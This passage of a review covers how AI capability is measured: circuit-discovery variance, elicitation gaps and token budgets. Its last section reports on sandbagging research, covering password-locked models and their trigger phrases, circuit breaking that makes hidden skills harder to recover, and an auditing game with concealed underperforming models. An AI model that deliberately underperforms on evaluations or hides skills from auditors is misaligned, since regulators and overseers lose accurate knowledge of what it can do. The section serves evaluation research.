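The prompts researchers use to find a circuit also affect which circuit they find. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences followed several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways.

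Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same tokens earlier. They varied only how common those tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections from one circuit also helped with the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99 per cent of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

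This weakens the argument that low overlap means separate mechanisms, which is most of Wu and colleagues' case. They do report one example of a difference in function. When they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead. More tests of that kind would show how often changing the template changes the computation itself.

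Test results also depend on whether the test keeps individual connections or whole components. A circuit found by these methods is a set of connections between components, but some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including many that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

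Even with the right connections, the wrong circuit can get the better average score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by four automatic methods. They scored each circuit by average KL divergence on one set of prompts, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another set. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the model less often. Some disagreement between the two measures is natural, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a large one may not. But Geng and colleagues also identify a flaw in the test. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it handles the replacements well. When they restored some of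 the original signals in 100 persistent cases where the KL score had ranked the pair wrongly, the ranking reversed in 96.

The choice of replacement activations can greatly affect how reliably a score ranks circuits. Among altered versions of the published greater-than circuit, the KL score was better for the worse of two circuits in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. A stronger search for circuits would not help, since it would only optimise a misleading score more effectively. An optimised intervention can even create the mechanism it appears to reveal. Geng and colleagues' measure of agreement also depends on resample ablation, so it cannot fully show how a circuit behaves inside the intact model.

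### The neuron that seemed to detect song titles

The same dependence on prompts affects claims about single neurons. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron responds to by running many sentences through the model and reading those that activate the neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

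Each search returned the highest-scoring sentences in its dataset, which may be very different from the highest-scoring sentences in the whole language. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. People reading the top ten sentences agreed that there was a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of randomly chosen combinations of neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets of ten random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real features of the sentences, but weak evidence that a neuron had one particular function.

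Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to BERT grouping similar sentences together. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset often come from the same cluster, so they share a topic whether or not the neuron represents it. Still, 1.9 per cent of the neuron–word pairs they checked behaved consistently, far more than chance would produce. In these pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets.

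### Certificates for a whole region

For some small networks, researchers can replace sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the model's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of a given image. The method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and a program called a *verifier* calculates a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two outputs. The method starts from the full model and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within the fixed distance.

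Hadad and colleagues compared the certified circuits with circuits found by the same procedure using sampled inputs in place of the verifier, on four image-recognition tasks. Depending on the task, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits from sampling held over the whole region of inputs, compared with 100 per cent of the certified ones. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but on one standard set of small images, certification took about 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took a quarter of a second. They also certified circuits against every replacement activation that a region of inputs can produce, so the results within that region do not depend on one choice of ablation. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and a region around a few images is a small part of all possible images.

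Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that does work for GPT-2 small. They run an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the components it selects almost every time. They prove, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that these components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of prompts. On IOI, the certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer connections than the ordinary one and was equally accurate.

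This certificate covers which components the method selects. It does not limit how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's on a particular sentence, so a certified circuit could still fail on sentences about kisses. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

### Can a partial description be good enough?

One reply to these tests is that a circuit can be useful without being right in every case. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99 per cent of the time. The greater-than circuit stayed close to the model even in the worst matched pair that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. Wu and colleagues add that some alarming scores for individual prompts come from how researchers calculate them. A common measure divides the circuit's effect by the model's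 effect. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit appears to be wrong by a factor of 21, although the difference is only 0.2. KL divergence doesn't involve this division, so the worst IOI cases need another explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a failure of the full model. Since the circuit picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but they did use it to work out which inputs to try.

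An incomplete circuit can explain what a model usually does and suggest where it will fail, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing outside the circuit matters. Someone trying to remove an ability by deleting the components behind it would need to establish that nothing else matters, because backup components could take over, as they did when GPT-2 small lost its three name movers.

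## How much capability do standard evaluations miss?

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance measured in an evaluation and the performance better elicitation would have shown. Its size varies greatly between tasks, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Models stopped improving within the usual token budget on a medical benchmark, but on hacking tasks, a budget 20 times larger raised the estimated length of task that the leading models could complete from about 2 hours to about 14.

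### From rewording to retraining

The weakest elicitation method is *prompting*, which changes only the wording of the request. For instance, asking a model to work step by step makes it write out intermediate results that it can then use. *Worked examples* add solved cases to the prompt, such as the three sums that helped the small model to add.

*Tools* let the model do things it cannot do by writing text alone, such as running code or searching the web. *Scaffolding* is the software that passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. A model that works through a task this way is called an *agent*.

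*Repeated attempts* help for the same reason that more random tests reveal rarer misbehaviour. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent tries. This is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right. In a review of scoring methods, METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, cites evidence for both the benefit and this limit. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems with one try, over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. But where no automatic check exists, common ways of choosing among the answers, such as a majority vote, stop improving after several hundred samples.

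A *larger token budget* lets a single attempt run longer, so the model can reason more, test its work and recover from mistakes. *Test-time compute*, or *inference compute*, is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training.

Fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning* change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, so it can find methods that no example showed. These two techniques draw out the most capability, but they may also teach an ability that the original model lacked, as with the five hundred sums.

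### Two early estimates

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with an amount of computation C scores better after an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need C′ to match the improved score, the gain is C′/C. Often they could calculate only a minimum. For example, Toolformer, a model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

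| Means | What the researchers added | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A request to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks |
| Worked examples | A few solved cases | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others |
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others, with fine-tuning to use them | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates |
| Scaffolding | Software for planning and learning from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark |
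| Repeated attempts | 100 answers, with a second model choosing the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark |
| Fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on human preferences, after fine-tuning on examples | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

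These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, often by the researchers who had introduced the technique and had good reason to test it where it worked. A gain of 20 on arithmetic from a calculator does not make a model better at anything else, whereas extra training usually improves performance broadly. Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong, because nobody knew how much the techniques would add in combination.

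In 2024, METR measured the gap directly, to inform how large a safety margin evaluators should leave. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a web server or fixing a fault on one, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. The raw model, with a simple scaffold and a worked example in its prompt, succeeded on 5 per cent. After OpenAI's *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, it succeeded on 30 per cent, about as large an improvement as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added more tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

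The first gain may be too large, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR's choice of tasks probably exaggerated both gains, because it left out some kinds of task on which an early agent had never succeeded. The gains could also be too low, because METR could not retrain GPT-4 freely and did not try several obvious techniques. METR tentatively concluded that further elicitation adds much less once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

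### Budgets of millions of tokens

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Later models keep improving past that point, so a score at one fixed budget is much less informative. The alternative is to plot the score against the budget, which AISI calls a *capability curve*. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

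*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from AISI, drew such curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. The main experiment ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. The six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same simple scaffold. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

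Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, the software reported whether each answer was right. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' usual defaults. Budgets in published tests of the two software benchmarks vary widely, so for these the table counts only the gain beyond the largest published budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
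|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Token budgets still matter in software, even though the gains there were small. AISI's post on the same research reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore have missed a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens, but almost nothing by stopping at 16 million. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain amounts to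 less than one and a half of them.

The other two benchmarks test hacking, and AISI had collected those results earlier. One is a set of 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had stopped improving at a low level, and the newest had stopped after completing most of the steps.

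In an earlier test by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so the lower limit would have hidden those successes. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the cost grows exponentially if each further gain requires another doubling.

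An evaluator who allows plenty of tokens can still underestimate a model by dividing them into too few or too many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 per cent on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

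### Feedback is a form of help

Telling a model whether its answer is right gives it information that it may not have in real use. Suppose a model can narrow a question down to 20 possible answers but has no idea which is correct. If it can submit 20 answers and is told whether each one is right, it will always succeed. This shows that the model can find the answer with a perfect checker, which is different from knowing the answer.

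The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting the model submit more than one answer added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

Even the runs without feedback included some help, because the scoring gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. A user who received five different answers would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

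*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a November test of how well agents organise scattered information, shows how much using the answer key to choose among runs can affect a score. Picking the best of three runs with the key added 4.5 points to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Combining the three runs without the key changed the score by −0.2 points using consensus and +0.5 points using majority vote.

Whether an evaluation should allow feedback depends on the danger being tested. An attacker breaking into a computer can see whether an attempt has worked, and a programmer can run the code, so a test with feedback resembles real use for hacking and software. A patient who asks for a diagnosis can't check the answer in this way. McFadyen and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend that evaluators report which kind of feedback they gave.

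### Time horizons and the longest tasks

A *time horizon* expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that with 2.5 million tokens it would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in the test.

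To calculate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In the usual model, the probability of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a reflects the agent's general ability and b how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which P(t) = 0.5, which is e^(a/b). The 80 per cent horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter as long.

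AISI had kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and warned that the limit understated what they could do. When it recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens, the estimate for the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the previous year became about 60 per cent steeper. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

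A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum grew in proportion to the time a human would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, was never finished by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it under a lower limit, regardless of ability.

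This relationship implies that if tokens were the only obstacle, raising the limit 20-fold would have let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The estimated horizon rose only sevenfold, which suggests that many failures had other causes. Task length alone also doesn't determine which tasks a token limit cuts off. With only 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

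The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set was estimated at 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon requires extrapolating the fitted curve beyond those tasks. AISI said at the time that without the lower limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size.

A summary of another study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives a similar result. When researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, using 10 million tokens, the model's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But rerunning only the failures inflates the gain, because it gives unlucky failures a second chance without retesting lucky successes.

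Some errors in time horizons make models look better than they are. METR (2026) examined the effect of uncertainty about how long its tasks take people. Using one method, it estimated that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent. The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

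### What a failure at the limit means

An agent that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more, or it might have wasted the ones it had. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one agent completed 1 of 48 construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. In 26 of those runs, it submitted the empty template because it had used up its tokens before writing anything. Telling the agent its token budget in the prompt reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, so a prompt change fixed part of the apparent token shortage.

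Other agents stop too early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) ranked models by how much their scores improved after the first 5 per cent of the budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came sixth and seventh when the ranking used the budget they were allowed, but first and second when it used the time they spent working. A larger budget can't show whether an agent would keep improving if the agent stops before using it, so some tests don't let the agent stop.

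### Where more effort changed little

HealthBench is the clearest case of a small gap. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added 0.3 points. A model's answer to a medical question may depend largely on what it already knows, since it cannot run a program to check a diagnosis. McFadyen and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but cannot separate it from two others: the automatic judge may not have scored better answers higher, or the scaffold may have suited the task badly.

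*InfoOrgBench* also found no benefit from higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model think for longer before acting. GPT-5.6 Terra used 12 per cent more tokens, and its average score fell by 1.0 points, which is small enough to be chance. However, a 12 per cent increase is a weak test of whether larger budgets help.

Better scaffolding can also make surprisingly little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, their own programs for letting their models write software, so many people suspected that METR was underestimating models by using simpler scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026 with two models from 2025. Its ReAct scaffold only lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. Its Triframe scaffold asks copies of the model to propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

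Neither commercial program gave a significantly longer time horizon. METR *bootstrapped* the comparison, recalculating it on many random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. METR then raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

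Codex might have done better with GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model trained for it, and METR thought that small changes to how it ran both programs could have helped moderately. Both programs also usually work with a person who checks on them, whereas METR's agents worked alone. Still, the test's result agrees with METR's 2024 experiment, in which its own improvements added little to a competent simple agent. In that experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one while running the same GPT-4 model, so the choice of scaffold seems to matter most when the existing one is bad.

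### Why newer models lose more

AISI wrote in March 2026 that until recently, larger budgets had rarely changed the results of its hacking tests, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently, and less regularly by using fewer tokens. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

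*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) offers an explanation based on reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, seem to have benefited from more thinking only up to about the length they had practised in training. If the longest practice attempts used 100,000 tokens, a million would be no better. Some recent models keep improving far beyond the amount of computation they used on almost any training task, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*. This would make dangerous capabilities much harder to test for, because evaluators could no longer assume that a model stops improving beyond the amount of computation it used in training. Outsiders cannot easily check the explanation, because the companies do not publish how much computation they use on each training task.

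Extra test-time compute does not make a weak model equal to a strong one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to make up for it, and that models with more training still score higher with the same test-time compute. Large amounts of test-time compute are therefore most important when evaluating the models that already look strongest.

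METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. AISI has released a tool, described in its *Optimal stopping*, that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. This can free computation for the long tasks that need it.

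### Old models in new papers

Many academic papers miss capability in a different way, by testing models that better ones have already surpassed. *Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 papers on medicine, law, programming, education and science. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale where GPT-5 scores 150. At the estimated time of testing, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it has been growing by about 4 points a year.

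Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so most of these gaps rely on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers with both an explicit date and a model score, the median gap was much smaller, at 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than the rest, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the delay. In both groups, the typical paper tested a model below the best available.

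Few papers describe their elicitation well enough for a reader to judge what they missed. Of the papers that tested reasoning models and had full text available, 21.2 per cent stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet the audit estimates that 52.5 per cent of abstracts presented their conclusions as applying to AI in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with one plain prompt and no tools.

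*Frontier Lag* did not repeat any of the tests with newer models or better elicitation, so some of the reported failures might persist under those conditions. The HealthBench results suggest that, at least in medicine, more tokens alone would not always remove them.

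## Can elicitation recover a capability known to be hidden?

An ordinary evaluation can show that a score rises with more effort, but not how far it remains below the model's best. When METR's improvements added little to its GPT-4 agents, the agents might have reached their limit, or METR might have run out of good ideas. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a model whose best performance they already know. They can make one by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators then try to recover the skill without the password.

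Such models also stand in for models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation. A developer might train a model to sandbag in order to mislead a regulator. A model could also sandbag without anyone intending it, if training gave it goals that a low score would serve.

### How to lock a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built each *password-locked model* from a strong model and a weak one. For programming, the strong model was Deepseek-7B-Coder and the weak one was the much smaller Pythia-1B. They first trained the weak model to imitate good answers, so that it would make real but poor attempts. They then fine-tuned the strong model on good answers to problems that included the password and on the weak model's answers to problems that didn't.

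The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80 per cent of the examples with poor answers, a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, took its place. The model had to learn the particular sentence, because reacting to any odd addition would have given the wrong result.

The password also supplies the answer key. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express recovery as

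R = (E − L) / (P − L),

where L is the locked model's accuracy, P is its accuracy with the password, and E is its accuracy after someone has tried to elicit the skill without the password. If a model scores 20 per cent when locked and 70 per cent with the password, an evaluator who gets it to 60 per cent has recovered 0.8 of the hidden performance. R can exceed 1, since P is only what the password brings out, and fine-tuning may bring out more or teach something new.

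### What a few good examples recover

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock four skills by fine-tuning on *demonstrations*, problems paired with good answers. For programming, competition mathematics and explaining faults in code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. The fourth task, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge called MMLU, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a whole program does, and is easier to memorise.

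With enough demonstrations, the models came close to the accuracy they had with the password on every task except explaining faults in code. On that task, using reference explanations as demonstrations left a large gap, which closed when the strong model's own explanations were used instead.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious obstacle. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below the accuracy they reached with the password, no matter how many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

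Unlocking one skill usually unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, a model did as well on the other branches as if the demonstrations had covered them all. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, training on either skill restored the other. This happened even when each skill had its own password, although those locks worked less well to begin with. On MMLU, the unlocking spread further for some subjects than for others.

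An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can grade answers can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model gave few correct answers to reinforce.

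Some of these locks may have been fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's *bad* answers also raised accuracy slightly, though the effect was too small to explain the main results. Greenblatt and colleagues also compared locks added by fine-tuning with locks trained in from the start, using tiny models that applied lists of simple functions to four numbers. The locks trained in from the start could still be removed, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations.

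### Locks that go deeper

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made password locks harder to remove in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) with a method called *circuit breaking*. After adding a lock, they trained both the model's activations and its answers to be different whenever the password was missing. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden skill. *Steering*, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

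*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) has since compared more methods on both kinds of lock, each in a raw Mistral model and in one trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Search | Password lock, raw | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, raw | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
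|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No single method was best on all four models. On the raw model with a plain password lock, an evaluator who relied on fine-tuning all the weights would have measured accuracy 30 points lower than one who used five solved examples. On the circuit-broken raw model, fine-tuning beat the five examples by 31 points. Niyigaba and colleagues do not give accuracy with the password, so these figures rank the methods but don't show what share of the hidden skill each recovered.

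The demonstrations here were multiple-choice questions, the only type for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. This may explain why the weak results for fine-tuning on the plain locks seem to conflict with theirs. Results also varied widely between training runs.

The ranking of elicitation methods changed with the model even when there was no lock in the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to underperform on MMLU and then tried to overcome the instruction. Mistral-24B scored 16 per cent with five solved examples in its prompt and an average of 68 per cent after fine-tuning on four demonstrations. Qwen3-32B scored higher with the prompt (73 per cent) than after fine-tuning (64 per cent).

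Tan and colleagues studied why circuit breaking makes a lock harder to remove. They built 48 locked models and looked for the direction in the activations that best separated honest runs from underperforming ones. In the 33 models without circuit breaking, they reset the activations along that direction, at a single layer, to their usual value in honest runs. This recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 models, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%. The same method failed in all 15 circuit-broken models, where many layers had changed at once. An auditor could not directly copy the method, because finding the direction required examples of the model answering honestly.

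A second method did work on the circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues stored the internal data that the password leaves behind for later parts of the prompt to use, and inserted it into runs without the password. This restored the skill completely, and data from wrong passwords of a similar format did too. They prove that inserting the stored data gives the same result as typing the text, which implies that typing one of those wrong passwords would also have restored the skill. Tan and colleagues had trained their models with either the right password or none, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had also included wrong ones. How hard a hidden skill is to find therefore depends partly on how carefully someone hid it.

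### Finding the underperformers among normal models

In all these experiments, the evaluators knew that the model was hiding something. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at AISI, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, they were not told which models were. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Oak's password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

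The three normal models had deliberate distractions. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8B model with extra layers that did nothing, to make it look like a large model performing badly. The blue team had an openly labelled copy of the 8B model for comparison.

For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team was not allowed to train the models. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three normal models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy, so it classified one of the five correctly. It then had 80 more hours with training allowed. For each task, it repeatedly fine-tuned the suspect model on one successful answer from a stronger model. This exposed Cedar and helped clear Maple, bringing the number of correct classifications to two out of five.

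In the second phase, the blue team also changed a correct answer to a wrong one. It had no time to train Oak on hacking tasks, so it trained Oak on other tasks and checked whether its hacking improved. It found no improvement and concluded that Oak was not hiding any hacking ability. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, and its accuracy on hacking tasks rose by about 35 percentage points.

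The table includes tests from both phases and from after the game.

| Search | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Repeated tool failures in Oak | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, and false alarms on normal models |
| Trying many prompts | An 8-point gain for Oak in hacking | Cedar gained less than Yew did |
| Classifiers trained to detect deception from activations | High scores for Cedar | Oak, and false alarms caused by double negatives |
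| Adding noise to the weights | An average gain of 9 per cent where the models were sandbagging | A gain of 4 per cent where they were performing well |
| Training on one demonstration of the same task | All the hidden performance of both models | Gains in normal models too |
| Training on a different task | Much of Cedar's hidden performance | Oak's hacking skill |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Nothing | Both models |

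Oak's result limits what one can conclude from the earlier finding that unlocking one skill can unlock others. Greenblatt and colleagues had locked all the skills they tested, so training on one could weaken a lock that covered the rest. Oak was not underperforming on the other tasks, so training on them did not push it to change how it handled hacking.

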